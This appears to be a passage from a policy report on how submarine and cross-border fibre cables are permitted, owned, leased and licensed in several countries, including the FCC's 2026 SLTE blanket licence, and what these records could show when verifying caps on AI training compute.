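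Laying an international telecom cable further out requires no marine licence, although dredging or protective works may require one. According to the official notes to the *Marine and Coastal Access Act 2009*, cables that serve activities such as mineral extraction need a licence in all UK waters. Because the licensing authority cannot refuse an international telecom cable, it has little reason to investigate the cable's customers. The UK also doesn't license telecom networks individually, and operators instead follow general conditions set by Ofcom, the communications regulator.

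Ireland divides the decision between two bodies. The Maritime Area Regulatory Authority (MARA) first grants a maritime area consent, a right to occupy part of the seabed. The company can then apply for planning permission. Clark (2026), in *Overview of Maritime Area Consent Process*, explains that MARA makes no environmental decision and holds no public consultation at the first stage. MARA does check whether the applicant has the money and technical ability to build, run and eventually remove the cable. It publishes details of applications on its website.

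Amazon has used this process for Fastnet, its planned 6,300-kilometre cable between Ireland and the United States. The Southern Star's *Amazon clears planning hurdles for 6300km US-Ireland fiber optic cable project* reports that the consent lasts 30 years, with two for planning and construction, 25 for operation and three for removal. Amazon applied for the consent itself, so readers can identify the cloud company directly from the Irish record.

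### Permits that concern telecommunications

Singapore has little coastline to spare, and its government chooses where cables land. New ones may come ashore only at designated sites, of which there were three in February 2026, according to IMDA's *Guidelines on Deployment of Submarine Cables into Singapore* (2026). IMDA, the telecom regulator, describes four steps:

1. The company obtains an operator's licence from IMDA, or has its existing one amended. It submits a description of the cable, its business plans and the proposed route and landing site.
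2. The planning authority approves the use of land, after consulting other agencies on matters such as shipping and pollution.
3. The port authority reviews the work at sea.
4. The land authority grants a temporary right to occupy state land and seabed.

If the steps had to run one after another, the process would take about ten months. IMDA considers whether the company can finance the cable, how Singapore would benefit and whether the design makes good use of space. It expects applicants to plan spare stubs of cable near the shore, so that later systems can connect without new work there.

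In the second step, applicants must also submit a drawing that shows the exact position of the beach manhole and the connection to a landing station or data centre. The drawing would help a researcher trace a cable towards a compute site, but IMDA's guidelines don't provide for publishing it. Outsiders can see a list of licensed operators, which is linked from BeforeUdig, a service for people planning excavations.

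The list of licensees may not identify the companies behind a cable. The Singaporean company Keppel announced that its subsidiary Keppel Midgard Holdings had received a licence in connection with the Bifrost cable, and named Facebook and the carrier Telin as partners (Keppel, 2021). The list would name the subsidiary, but a reader would need the press release to learn that Facebook was involved.

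Australia asks applicants much more about ownership. Only a licensed carrier can apply for a permit. On ACMA's form, *Application for a permit to install a submarine cable in Australian waters* (2025), the carrier must state whether it is acting for another person or company and, if so, identify them. Applicants must also explain who owns and controls the cable. ACMA's guide for applicants, *Submarine cable installation permits* (2025), defines control to include informal understandings and influence through intermediate companies.

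Applicants for an Australian submarine cable permit must tell the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) the cable's capacity, the markets it will serve, its route in Australian waters and the locations of the beach manhole and landing station. ACMA sends each application to the heads of two government departments within two business days. The home affairs minister can direct ACMA to refuse a permit on security grounds after consulting the prime minister and the minister responsible for telecoms.

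Getting a permit in Australia is fairly quick and cheap. ACMA's *Apply to install a submarine cable* gives a target of 25 business days for a cable that enters one of the country's protection zones and 60 for one that stays outside them, though extensions are possible. The fee is about A$5,400 for a cable that enters a zone and A$6,300 for one that doesn't. Applicants in the second group also pay a A$25,000 deposit in case ACMA needs outside experts.

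Much less of this is public. ACMA's *International submarine cables landing in Australia* is a map of approximate locations. Members of the public can request a copy of a permit application under the freedom of information law, but some material is exempt. ACMA's *Log 195* (2026) records that officials created a document to answer a request for a list of every installation permit since 2005, and released it in full. They had to create the document, which suggests that no such list was available before.

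Even a complete list might contain unfamiliar names. For example, a carrier called Perch Infrastructure formally requested the larger protection zone off Sydney to cover the planned Tabua cable, which will run to Fiji and the United States (ACMA 2025). The iTnews article *Google's Tabua cable to be covered by extended Sydney protection zone* identifies the cable as Google's. In Western Australia, the cable supplier SubCom obtained a permit to clear up to 1.97 hectares of marine vegetation for new cables. The cables are for Google's global network, according to permit documents from the state's environment department (DWER 2026). A researcher looking for Google's cables could therefore learn something from environmental permits.

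China and India both rely heavily on domestic carriers. Chinese rules from 1989 require state approval to survey a cable's route and again to lay the cable. Separate rules reserve international gateways for state-owned carriers, so a company with a compute site in China would normally have to lease its international link from one of them. In India, landing a cable has traditionally required a local company with a licence for international long-distance service. The 2Africa cable, which Meta partly owns, lands in Mumbai through the Indian carrier Bharti Airtel. In both countries, the carrier is likely to be the company officials know best, and it would also hold the contract with any AI company that leased capacity.

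The table compares the four countries with the clearest published procedures.

| Country | Who decides | What the permission covers | What applicants disclose about owners and capacity | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | MMO or Natural Resources Wales at sea, local planners on land | Seabed, environment and building work | Mainly the applicant's identity | Notices and application documents |
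| Ireland | MARA, then the planning authorities | Occupation of the seabed, then planning and environment | The applicant's identity, finances and technical ability | Details of applications |
| Singapore | IMDA and the planning, port and land authorities | Telecoms, land use and work at sea | Business plans and a detailed description of the cable | The list of licensed operators |
| Australia | ACMA, which the home affairs minister can overrule on security grounds | Telecoms, security and the route | Owners, anyone with control and the cable's capacity | An approximate map, and other records on request |

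None of the four jurisdictions appears to ask applicants whether a cable will carry AI training. Australia comes closest with its question about markets, but an applicant could truthfully answer "cloud services" without mentioning AI training.

### One cable with a file in two countries

Amazon MCS Ireland Ltd applied to the Irish government in May 2022 for a foreshore licence to install a cable called Beaufort. It used this older type of licence because the Maritime Area Regulatory Authority (MARA) did not yet exist. The public notice, gov.ie's *FS007361 Beaufort Sub-Sea Fibre Optic Cable System*, describes a route from Kilmore Quay, in County Wexford, to South Wales and Cornwall. It gives 22 December 2023 as the date of the decision and links to the application form and maps. It does not name the company that will operate the British end.

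The Welsh file began almost four years later under another company's name. Natural Resources Wales' *Marine licence applications February 2026* (2026) lists application CML2606 from Apollo Submarine Cable System Limited, for Newgale beach in Pembrokeshire. The agency's *Notice of Application for Beaufort Submarine Cable System* (2026) names the cable and directs readers to a free public register. The notice gives Apollo as the applicant and does not mention Amazon.

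Apollo also needed planning permission for work on land. According to Sinclair's *Ireland-UK fibreoptic cables to be connected at Pembrokeshire beach*, the statement supporting its application describes Apollo as a wholly owned Vodafone subsidiary that will operate the network in the UK. The statement gives Kilmore Quay as the Irish landing point and better internet connectivity as the project's purpose. By July, Apollo had a second marine licence for Newgale, CML2607, according to Natural Resources Wales' *Marine licence applications July 2026* (2026).

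The Irish and Welsh files both mention the name Beaufort and the village of Kilmore Quay, so a reader can match them. Read alone, the Irish notice suggests an Amazon cable, and the Welsh file suggests a Vodafone project to improve broadband. Together, they show a cloud company at one end, a telecom carrier at the other, and the exact landing place in each country. *New Beaufort Subsea Fibre Cable Between Ireland and UK Makes Progress* (Jackson, 2026) describes the cable as a joint plan by Amazon and Vodafone.

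Matching the files also raises the question of whether Vodafone owns part of Beaufort or is only landing and operating the Welsh end for Amazon, which neither notice would raise alone. The answer matters because the cable is unusually large. Jackson reports up to 96 fibre pairs, four times as many as EXA Meridian will have. The two landing points are only about 105 kilometres apart in a straight line, not much further than WhiteFiber's two linked data centres, but any compute sites would probably be further inland. Dublin, for example, is about 130 kilometres north of Kilmore Quay.

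A third file may help, because Jackson expects a branch to Bude, in Cornwall, and the company that lands it would need a marine licence from the MMO. The cable is still awaiting an Irish planning decision, which is expected at the end of 2026, according to Wexford Hub's *Amazon submits application for subsea fibre optic cable off Wexford* (2026).

The two applications were easy to match because both applicants used the same name for the cable. If Apollo had called its part the Newgale project, a researcher would have had to compare landing points and dates. A researcher who looked in 2023 would have found an Irish application but no Welsh one.

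### The European Union's mapping

The European Union has tried to describe its members' cables together. In February 2024 the European Commission adopted a recommendation on cable security and announced plans for an expert group, according to Bird & Bird's *Commission Recommendation on secure and resilient submarine cable infrastructures*. The group, made up of experts from member states and the Commission, published its map and risk assessment in October 2025.

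The European Commission's *Report on Security and Resilience of EU Submarine Cable Infrastructures* (2025) draws its data mainly from a contracted study by the consultancies Analysys Mason and Axiom and from member states, which contributed through meetings and written exchanges with the Commission. The 38-page main report is public and covers the cables, the risks and a method for stress tests. A 128-page annex, the European Commission's *Security and Resilience of EU Submarine Cable Infrastructures* (2025), has a chapter on laws and administrative procedures.

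The experts reached a tentative agreement in November 2025 on a "toolbox" of security measures and a list of priority cable projects, according to slides from the European Commission (2025). The Commission presented both on 5 February 2026. The toolbox has six strategic measures and four technical and support measures, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission approves new ‘toolbox’ to reinforce safety of submarine cables*. The Commission also set aside €347 million for cable projects, including €20 million for a first call to improve repair capacity.

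In 2026 none of this was a compulsory registry. An EU recommendation is not legally binding, and the expert group is informal. Two EU directives from 2022, on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, require companies to take security measures and report serious incidents. Cable operators don't have to list their customers in the Commission's map.

The mapping's purpose also limits its use for tracing pooled training. The experts wanted to know which failures would do the most harm, such as the loss of an island's only cable. A private wavelength between two compute sites would rank low, because nobody except the company would lose service if it failed. Member states may have given the experts more detail than the Commission published, and an inspectorate that had those states' cooperation could ask for it.

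### Permissions at a land border

A fibre cable buried across a land border has no landing, so most of the permits above do not apply to it. In the United States, the Cable Landing License Act covers only submarine cables. A carrier that offers international service to the public needs an FCC authorisation under section 214 of the Communications Act, but this covers a service, often to nearly every country, and the carrier does not have to apply separately for each fibre that crosses the border. A company that builds a link for its own traffic does not need this authorisation.

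The FCC's annual capacity reports cover only submarine cables. In 2023 the FCC proposed that international carriers tell it where their facilities cross the Canadian and Mexican borders, which suggests that it had no complete list of these crossings at the time.

Other permissions cover the land a cable crosses. The International Boundary Commission, which maintains the border between the United States and Canada, must approve construction within ten feet of the line. On the Mexican border, a separate joint commission examines works that could affect the Rio Grande or its flood defences. The builder also needs agreements with landowners, and perhaps with a railway or bridge operator. Officials at these bodies check whether a trench will damage a boundary marker or a riverbank, and have no reason to ask how many wavelengths the fibre will carry. A researcher would have to collect these records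 one crossing at a time, and many of the private agreements would not be public.

Singapore's border with Malaysia has somewhat better records. Anyone who operates telecom systems and provides services in Singapore needs a licence, according to IMDA's *Guidelines on Submission of Application for Facilities-Based Operations Licence* (2025). A carrier with fibre on the causeway to Johor should therefore appear on the public list of operators. The list gives companies' names but not their crossings, and an AI company that leased fibre from the carrier would not need to be on it. If the carrier laid a submarine cable under the strait instead, it would also have to deal with the planning, port and land authorities. A causeway link and a submarine link, each about a kilometre long, could therefore leave very different records.

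In the European Union, a company can usually offer a public network in a member state after notifying the national regulator, without waiting for a licence. BEREC, which brings the regulators together, keeps a database of these notifications. It shows which companies operate in Sweden and which in Finland, but not where their fibres meet. A private network that serves only its owner generally falls outside this system, although the owner still needs permission to dig.

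There appears to be no official public list of the fibre crossings on any of these borders. The nearest substitute is the ITU's voluntary map of land networks. Records are therefore thinnest for the short land links that make a per-site cap easiest to evade. Carriers know where their fibre crosses because they send crews to repair it, so a government could order them to provide a list.

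## Who owns a cable, who uses it and who lights the fibre

Records of submarine cables show who owns a cable, but not necessarily whose data it carries or whose equipment sends the light. These roles can belong to three different companies. The owner has paid for the cable or a share of it, a capacity holder may use part of it, and the SLTE operator runs the terminal equipment at the ends, which the industry calls lighting the fibre. A carrier's list of its border crossings would have the same gap.

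Maps and landing licences mostly record owners. Someone checking a per-site cap would care more about capacity holders, who may include the AI company itself, and operators of submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE), who can measure how much data passes through it. A cloud company that builds a cable for its own traffic may fill all three roles.

### How a consortium divides capacity

The members of a consortium sign a contract, usually called a construction and maintenance agreement, that sets each member's share of the cost, votes and capacity. It also specifies which member will land the cable in each country and how members can upgrade the system or sell their shares.

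Consortia have divided capacity in two main ways. On many older cables, members bought units of capacity in proportion to their investment and shared one set of SLTE. Four carriers with equal holdings would each get a quarter of what the shared equipment could carry, and would have to agree before upgrading it. On many recent cables, as on the hypothetical one, each member gets whole fibre pairs and buys its own SLTE for them.

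Members probably know less about one another's use of a cable when it is divided by fibre pair. A team that runs shared submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) can see which member uses which channel, but a carrier with its own pairs and equipment has little reason to find out what its partners' pairs carry or who leases them.

New Cross Pacific is a consortium cable that has linked the United States with China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan since 2018. TeleGeography's map lists seven owners: China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Chunghwa Telecom, KT, Microsoft and SoftBank. The list shows that Microsoft, an American cloud company, shares the cable with three Chinese state-owned carriers. The FCC's file on the cable should also give each owner's share. The consortium agreement and the contracts in which members grant capacity to others normally stay private.

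### One fibre pair, four contracts

Suppose the network operator that holds a 15-year IRU over a dark pair on the hypothetical cable sublets a third of the pair's spectrum to a wholesaler. That third has room for 20 of the pair's 60 wavelengths. The wholesaler attaches its own SLTE and sells the AI company the use of one lit wavelength for three years.

| Contract | What the buyer gets | Who runs the SLTE | Public record |
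|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium agreement among four carriers | Four fibre pairs each | Each carrier, on the pairs it lights | Owners and landing points, on maps and in licence files, but not the agreement |
| IRU from a carrier to the network operator | One dark pair, or 24 terabits per second | The network operator | Usually none |
| Sublease from the network operator to the wholesaler | A third of the pair, or 8 terabits per second | The wholesaler, on its third | Usually none |
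| Wavelength sale from the wholesaler to the AI company | 400 gigabits per second | The wholesaler | Usually none |

A seller may announce a large IRU to attract other customers, and a listed company may mention one in its accounts. Most contracts are too small or too sensitive to publicise, so neither source is dependable. The FCC's annual capacity reports cover some of these rights, but outsiders do not see each company's figures.

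A right to use a fibre pair does not seem to count as an interest in the cable under the FCC's 5 per cent threshold for a landing licence, even though the network operator's pair is 6.25 per cent of the cable. The FCC's *Applicant/licensee requirements* (2025) applies the threshold to companies "owning or controlling" an interest in the cable system, and US security agencies describe companies that hold dark fibre under an IRU as unlicensed.

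The AI company is three contracts away from the carrier. An inspector who started with the carrier would have to ask the carrier, then the network operator, then the wholesaler to name its customer, and any of them might be in a country that refuses to help. Starting with the AI company would be quicker because it knows who bills it, but the inspector would first need a reason to suspect that company.

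### Open cables

Subleases like the wholesaler's depend on open cables, which let each customer attach its own SLTE. In the older arrangement, one supplier delivered the cable and its SLTE together, and the owners usually returned to that supplier for upgrades. Owners of an open cable can upgrade independently of one another, according to a handbook from the SLTE manufacturer Ciena that the FCC quotes.

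Where several customers share a fibre, filters at each end give each customer a band of wavelengths. Undersea amplifiers work best with a steady total amount of light, so whoever manages the shared fibre fills any empty band with dummy light. In the example, the network operator would do this, so it would know which band the wholesaler rents and could see whether the wholesaler had lit it.

It could not tell from the light how busy the wholesaler's channels were, because a wavelength normally shines just as brightly when it carries no useful data. The wholesaler could count the data entering and leaving its own SLTE. The carriers may therefore never have dealt with the company that knows how much the AI company sends.

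The SLTE may also be in a building that someone else owns. Applicants for a US landing licence must name the owner of any US landing station they do not own, according to the rules on CustomsMobile. The SLTE locations they report do not by themselves identify the operator, because a commercial data centre can house equipment for many network companies.

### The agencies' case for licensing SLTE

In May 2025 Team Telecom told the FCC that open cables had created a way round the licensing system. As the FCC recounts the argument in its June 2026 draft order, a company without a licence can obtain dark fibre on a licensed cable and attach SLTE in its own building. It can then route its traffic and monitor the link from its own operations centre, using its own staff and suppliers. This could give a company under a foreign adversary's control "connectivity comparable to operating their own communications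 cable" without any security review.

Both the network operator and the wholesaler in the example fit this description. Team Telecom could have examined all four carriers thoroughly without learning that either company existed.

The FCC agreed that there was a gap, but its information was too incomplete to show how large it was. That is one reason the FCC provided for the one-time collection in its August 2025 order.

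The FCC also needed legal authority over those companies. The Cable Landing License Act of 1921 requires a licence to "land or operate" a submarine cable, but Congress did not define "operate". In the draft, the FCC used a 1921 dictionary's definition, "to cause to perform certain work". A dark fibre carries nothing until someone lights it, so in the FCC's view whoever runs the SLTE operates the cable. The FCC also cited a 2012 case about telephone networks on land, in which a federal appeals court agreed that companies operate a fibre cable when they activate dark fibre with their own equipment.

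The FCC applied the same reasoning to a company that owns SLTE and leases it out. Such an owner may still be able to upgrade the equipment, see the traffic or stop it in an emergency.

INCOMPAS had already disputed the FCC's reading of the Act. Another trade body, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), wanted to limit licensing to companies with real operational control and exclude capacity users and equipment hosts.

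The FCC has the better argument about companies that light dark fibre, because they do nearly everything a cable operator does except own the fibre. It is less convincing in its wider claim, made in the draft, that the Act covers a company that operates "any specified function, material or otherwise" relating to a cable, which could include a maintenance contractor. US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a company that challenged the rule might persuade a judge to narrow it.

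The rule the FCC adopted covers only companies that own or operate SLTE. A broader rule requiring licences for capacity holders, IRU holders and lessees might have covered the AI company with its single wavelength. Some companies objected to that idea after the FCC opened its review of the cable rules in 2024, as the FCC noted the following year.

### The blanket licence

The FCC adopted that rule on 25 June 2026. In its announcement, the FCC (2026) called the connection between cables and land networks "one of the most vulnerable parts of the submarine cable networks". Companies that own or operate SLTE on a cable landing in the United States will need a licence, but most will not have to apply for one. The FCC grants a blanket licence by rule to every present and future SLTE owner or operator that has no landing licence of its own, unless an exclusion applies.

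A blanket licence is easy for companies to obtain, but granting it does not give the FCC a list of the companies that hold it. The FCC would learn about a blanket licensee only from a later filing or from another company.

According to Greenberg Traurig and Akin, two groups of companies cannot use the blanket licence. The first group includes companies that are controlled by a foreign adversary, are on the FCC's Covered List, or have lost or failed to obtain an FCC authorisation on security or law-enforcement grounds. The second includes companies with a record of certain offences in the past 20 years, such as fraud or a serious breach of a cable licence.

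According to Akin, these exclusions apply to new SLTE, meaning equipment the company does not own or operate before the order takes effect. A carrier under Chinese control that already runs SLTE on an American cable would therefore not lose it under this rule, but would have to report on it.

Blanket licensees must meet eight conditions. Some are general, such as obeying the FCC's rules and relevant treaties, and the FCC can revoke the licence of a company that fails to comply. The licence also gives no right to carry public telecommunications without a separate authorisation. Three conditions require paperwork:

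- Every licensee must file annual circuit capacity reports.
- Every licensee must write and follow a plan for the cybersecurity and physical security of its SLTE operations.
- Some must also file an SLTE Foreign Adversary Annual Report.

Owners and operators of submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) must file a foreign-adversary report if an adversary controls them, if they are on the Covered List or use equipment or services from it, or if they have lost an authorisation on security grounds. This applies even to companies that don't qualify for the blanket licence. A company must also file if the cable lands in a foreign-adversary country or if the SLTE is owned or operated from one. New Cross Pacific lands in China, which alone would require any SLTE operator without a landing licence to file. The report will give the equipment's location and the type of ownership interest. The FCC has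 not yet set a filing date.

In the example, the blanket licence would cover the network operator and the wholesaler. The four carriers already hold landing licences, and INCOMPAS (2026) cites a passage of the adopted order that excludes such companies from the new regime. The data centres that house the equipment would probably also be excluded, because the FCC's draft distinguished the owner of a building from a company that can access the SLTE or control it remotely.

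The AI company would need no licence for its wavelength, even for a far more demanding training run. The trillion-parameter example needed 8 terabits per second for synchronous training, with a generous allowance for peaks. That would take 20 wavelengths of 400 gigabits per second, exactly as many as the wholesaler has room for. The AI company could buy them all without owning or running any SLTE.

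Even an AI company that wanted a whole dark fibre pair might not need an FCC licence. In its comments, INCOMPAS asked the FCC what happens when the holder of an indefeasible right of use (IRU) hires another company that owns and operates the submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE). If the FCC answers that only the hired company needs a licence, an AI company could control all of a fibre pair's capacity while the FCC's licensing records listed its contractor instead.

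None of these companies needs the licence yet, because the FCC (2026) has delayed this requirement along with most of the other new rules.

### Who supported licensing and who opposed it

The proposal received 12 comments, 7 replies and 18 later submissions, and the FCC grouped the main positions in its draft. The Department of Homeland Security supported licensing in a letter of 7 January 2026. So did the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, and Anthropic, in a letter of 22 January.

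Microsoft opposed a licence for SLTE operators and suggested that they notify the FCC and certify certain facts instead. Several trade groups also opposed the licence, including the North American Submarine Cable Association and the International Connectivity Coalition. ITI called the proposal "overly broad". INCOMPAS objected on legal grounds but offered lighter alternatives in case the FCC went ahead.

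Other groups accepted licensing but wanted exemptions. The Submarine Cable Coalition, an industry group, supported a blanket licence if companies with landing licences did not need a second one. The FCC's final rule is close to that position. The Alaska Telecom Association wanted to exempt SLTE on certain domestic cables, and NCTA, which represents cable television and internet companies, wanted to exempt trusted operators.

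The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the president's adviser on telecoms policy, filed Team Telecom's comments about unlicensed SLTE operators in May 2025. But in February 2026 it and others suggested lighter measures, such as registration or notification, instead of a licence with standing conditions. The government's security and telecoms officials therefore seem to have disagreed more about how to regulate these operators than about whether the FCC needed to know about them.

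On 27 May the International Connectivity Coalition wrote to the FCC about Anthropic's letter, saying it contained various technical errors and showed a misunderstanding of cable vulnerabilities and regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC* (2026).

The coalition had an interest in discrediting a supporter of rules it opposed, but its corrections may still be right. Errors about how cables are vulnerable would make Anthropic's evidence less useful, but would do little to weaken Team Telecom's argument, which depends on how dark-fibre contracts work.

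The dispute concerned espionage, sabotage and foreign control of equipment, not verifying limits on AI. So Anthropic's support for licensing SLTE operators is not evidence that it would support using cable records to enforce a per-site cap.

### What the FCC still has to find out

Until the one-time collection is done, the FCC has no complete count of the companies the blanket licence would cover. It also does not know how often these companies sublet spectrum or hire others to run their equipment.

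In its August 2026 comment, FDD said the collection had already launched, but INCOMPAS wrote nine days later that it had not yet happened. INCOMPAS is probably right, because the government notice that FDD cites announces that the FCC is reviewing an information collection, and such a review normally takes place before any company has to answer. In its summary of the June order, Greenberg Traurig also described the collection as still to come.

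INCOMPAS complains that the FCC created the blanket licence without waiting for the results. It has also asked the FCC to clarify whether a vendor needs a licence if it owns or runs SLTE but has no right to send traffic. The FCC has also not made clear when the duties begin for a company that, for example, signs an IRU in January, tests its equipment in June and starts commercial service in September.

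FDD wants the FCC to go further now. It argues that under the blanket licence the FCC can't see which other companies use a licensee's equipment, and that licensees don't have to update their filings. The second complaint is overstated, since the order requires annual capacity reports, but those reports won't necessarily identify every user.

FDD argues more broadly that ownership is a poor guide to control. An outside company may manage the network, update the SLTE's software or repair the equipment remotely, and any of these jobs can give it access. FDD therefore wants cable licensees to keep enough information to identify everyone who owns, operates, services or can modify SLTE on their cables. It also wants licensees to impose security duties on those companies by contract. In June, the FCC asked for comments on such contract terms, and the deadline for replies passed on 25 September.

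INCOMPAS objects that cable owners would have to demand confidential information from customers who may also be their competitors. Contract terms could let an owner audit a customer or cut off its service after a breach, but such terms mainly protect the owner and do little to make the customer comply. INCOMPAS also cites a 2004 appeals court ruling that a federal agency cannot hand its decisions to outsiders unless Congress allows it.

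The legal objection is stronger against requiring cable owners to police their customers than against requiring them to keep a list. By INCOMPAS's own account, the court distinguished between gathering information and making decisions. A list would still reveal commercial secrets to a competitor, but SLTE operators could avoid that by reporting directly to the FCC.

The questions in the one-time collection also go to the cable licensees, and a carrier may know only the company it signed an indefeasible right of use (IRU) with.

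## Cables owned by cloud and AI companies

On many cables, an inspector who starts with a carrier may have to go through a network operator and a wholesaler to reach the company whose data the cable carries. When a cloud company owns the cable and fills it with its own traffic, the inspector may need to ask only that company. This could make inspection simpler, but the company also keeps nearly all the records and can change what the cable carries without signing a contract with anyone.

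### Owning a cable, a fibre pair or a right

A company-owned cable is one that a cloud or AI company owns mainly for its own traffic. In the simplest case, one company owns the whole cable. Amazon's planned Fastnet cable will be its first wholly owned cable, according to the Irish Examiner's *Amazon begins consultation on transatlantic data cable*.

The term also covers a fibre pair that such a company owns in a shared cable. The Havfrue cable, for example, connects New Jersey with Denmark, Ireland and Norway, and its main route has six fibre pairs. The five licence applicants named in the FCC's *Public Notice SCL00214S* include subsidiaries of Meta and Google. A company with its own pair can usually light it and route traffic over it as if it had a small cable to itself.

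An indefeasible right of use (IRU) over a dark fibre pair gives a company almost as much freedom as owning the pair, but someone else still owns the fibre. The difference has little effect on training, but it greatly affects what records show, because they usually name owners but not IRU holders.

TeleGeography lists more than 60 cables that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft own. Mauldin (2026), in *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings*, says the list covers only investments the companies have made public. The companies have also acquired whole or partial fibre pairs in other cables, and hold leases and IRUs on many more. Google may therefore have fibre between two countries even if the list shows no Google cable there. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop AI models but don't own big cloud businesses, are not on the list.

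### From telephone companies to cloud companies

Telephone companies used to be both the owners and the main customers of submarine cables. Four of them still own Southern Cross Cable Network, whose first Pacific cables date from 2000. According to RCR Wireless News, the network's president, Laurie Miller, told a panel in January 2026 that AT&T dominated in the past and "it was the carrier club", but that the network's customers are now the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies.

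Cloud companies began to own submarine cables when Google invested in Unity, a Pacific cable that entered service in 2010. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon later invested in cables or bought large amounts of capacity before a cable was built. *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps* (Mauldin, 2025) reports that carriers that run the internet's main long-distance networks still accounted for most demand in 2016. Content and cloud networks overtook them in 2017. By 2025 content and cloud networks had deployed 6,300 terabits per second of international capacity, more than three times as much as in 2021, and Mauldin puts their share of all used capacity at 75 per cent.

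That share covers more than four companies, because TeleGeography's category also includes Apple, Oracle, Alibaba, TikTok's parent company ByteDance and companies that rent out AI computing. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Hyperscalers Dominance of Subsea Cable Capacity to Increase in the AI Era* attributes about 75 per cent to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta between them, which is too high, though perhaps not by much. According to TeleGeography, as cited in the same article, these companies are taking part in more than two-thirds of planned cables.

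Carriers still led on a few routes at the end of 2024, including Europe to East Asia and Europe to sub-Saharan Africa. A cloud company linking sites on those routes may be more likely to need a carrier's fibre.

### The current projects

Meta announced its largest Atlantic cable, Petal, in September 2026. According to Meta's *Announcing Petal, a First-of-its-Kind Transoceanic Subsea Cable* (2026), Petal will be the first cable to carry a petabit (1,000 terabits) per second across an ocean. The Japanese supplier NEC is working with Meta on the system, and the French carrier Orange is helping plan the landing on France's Atlantic coast.

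Petal's extra capacity comes from fibres that will each have two cores, the narrow channels that carry the light, instead of the usual one. *Inside Petal* (Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell, 2026) says Meta could also have doubled capacity by putting 48 ordinary fibre pairs in one cable or by using a second band of colours. Petal will instead have 24 pairs of two-core fibre, equivalent to 48 ordinary pairs. Each of those 48 would carry about 21 terabits per second, the same as a pair in EXA Meridian. Synchronous training of the trillion-parameter model, at an average of 1.6 terabits per second, would use 0.16 per cent of Petal's capacity.

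Two-core fibre will also make it harder to compare cables across official files. Meta's planned Aurora cable has 24 fibre pairs, the same as Petal, but half the capacity, so a researcher who compared only pair counts would think the two were the same size. Applicants for a US licence must give both the number of fibre pairs and the design capacity of each segment, according to the rules on CustomsMobile.

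| Cable and owner | Route | Design | Planned service | Purpose the company gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petal, Meta | United States–France, 7,000 km | 24 two-core pairs, 1,000 terabits per second | 2029 | More capacity and reliability for general communications |
| Aurora, Meta | New Jersey–Denmark, 7,268 km | 24 pairs, 497 terabits per second | January 2028 | Capacity, resilience and competition |
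| Candle, Meta with regional carriers | Japan, Taiwan, the Philippines, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, 8,000 km | 24 pairs, 570 terabits per second | 2028 | Better connectivity in the region |
| Waterworth, Meta | United States, Brazil, South Africa, India and Australia, 50,000 km | 24 pairs | No public date as of May 2026 | Connectivity for "AI innovation", among other uses |
| Fastnet, Amazon | Maryland–County Cork, 6,300 km | Over 320 terabits per second | 2028 | Cloud computing and AI |

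Meta (2025) gives the details of Candle, and SiliconANGLE's *AWS to build Fastnet subsea internet cable* (2025) gives Fastnet's capacity and date. TweakTown's *Meta plans 50,000km undersea cable* gives Waterworth's length and countries. Meta had not committed to a completion date for Waterworth when TechRadar published *Europe races Meta and Japan to launch first Petabit-class submarine cable*.

Google's newest Atlantic project is Sol, which will run from Florida to Spain via Bermuda and the Azores. In the Pacific, Google is finishing two cables that will connect the United States and Australia, Honomoana through French Polynesia and Tabua through Fiji.

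None of these companies appears to have named AI training as a use for its cable. Meta's announcement of Petal mentions WhatsApp messages, news and streamed music, but not AI. Meta (2025) said Waterworth would provide the "high speed connectivity needed to drive AI innovation". Engadget's *Meta confirms it's building its own subsea cable* notes that Meta gave little detail of how it would use the cable. According to Saxena (2025), Amazon says Fastnet is meant to improve connectivity for cloud computing and AI, which could mean only carrying users' questions and the answers.

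These announcements don't mention training, but they are publicity, so the omission is weak evidence that the cables won't carry training traffic. A company that announces a cable three years before it opens may not yet know how it will divide the traffic, and if it does know, it has no obligation to say.

### Finding the parent company

Cloud companies usually apply for licences through subsidiaries. Aurora is a good example because the applicant's name, Edge Cable Holdings USA, gives no hint of Meta. The company applied to the FCC on 17 August 2026, as Butler (2026), in *Meta Files Aurora Cable License for Denmark*, reports. A researcher who had only the application could trace the cable as follows:

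1. Look in the application for the applicant's main shareholders, who should include Meta.
2. Check the name against other licences. In the FCC's *Cable Landing Licenses Granted since 2016*, Edge Cable Holdings USA is the applicant for Echo, a Pacific cable that Meta has publicly described as one of its projects.
3. Look up the landing stations. The company NJFX owns the one in Manasquan, New Jersey, and the network operator Arelion owns the one in Blaabjerg, on Denmark's west coast.
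4. Look for data centres that belong to the parent company. Meta has a large campus in Odense, about 140 kilometres east of Blaabjerg.

The first three steps rest on official or published records, but the fourth is a guess about where the traffic goes. Aurora could connect to Odense, but it could also serve Meta's users across northern Europe or its data centre in Sweden, and the licence file would be the same in each case.

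Searching by subsidiary works less well for companies that use several. Google obtained the licence for Grace Hopper through GU Holdings, but its applicant for Sol is Starfish Infrastructure, according to the FCC (2026). Amazon Data Services used to be called Vadata. In Ireland, Amazon MCS Ireland applied for the cable that became Fastnet, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon files for Ireland to US subsea cable*.

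The applications normally ask for permission to run the cable privately, which reveals little about how it will be used. For example, Meta and Amazon proposed CAP-1, a cable between California and the Philippines. In Edge Cable Holdings USA and Amazon Data Services' *Amended and Restated Joint Application for Cable Landing License* (2021), the two companies said they would use the capacity as an "input" for their affiliates' services or provide it in bulk. Using it as an input could mean carrying training updates, video or backups.

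Local planning files can reveal some locations that the FCC withholds. SubTel Forum reports that Cork County Council has approved Amazon's landing station for Fastnet at Tullyneasky West, about 5 kilometres from Clonakilty. The cable will come ashore at Owenahincha beach, and the site will have its own electrical substation and generators.

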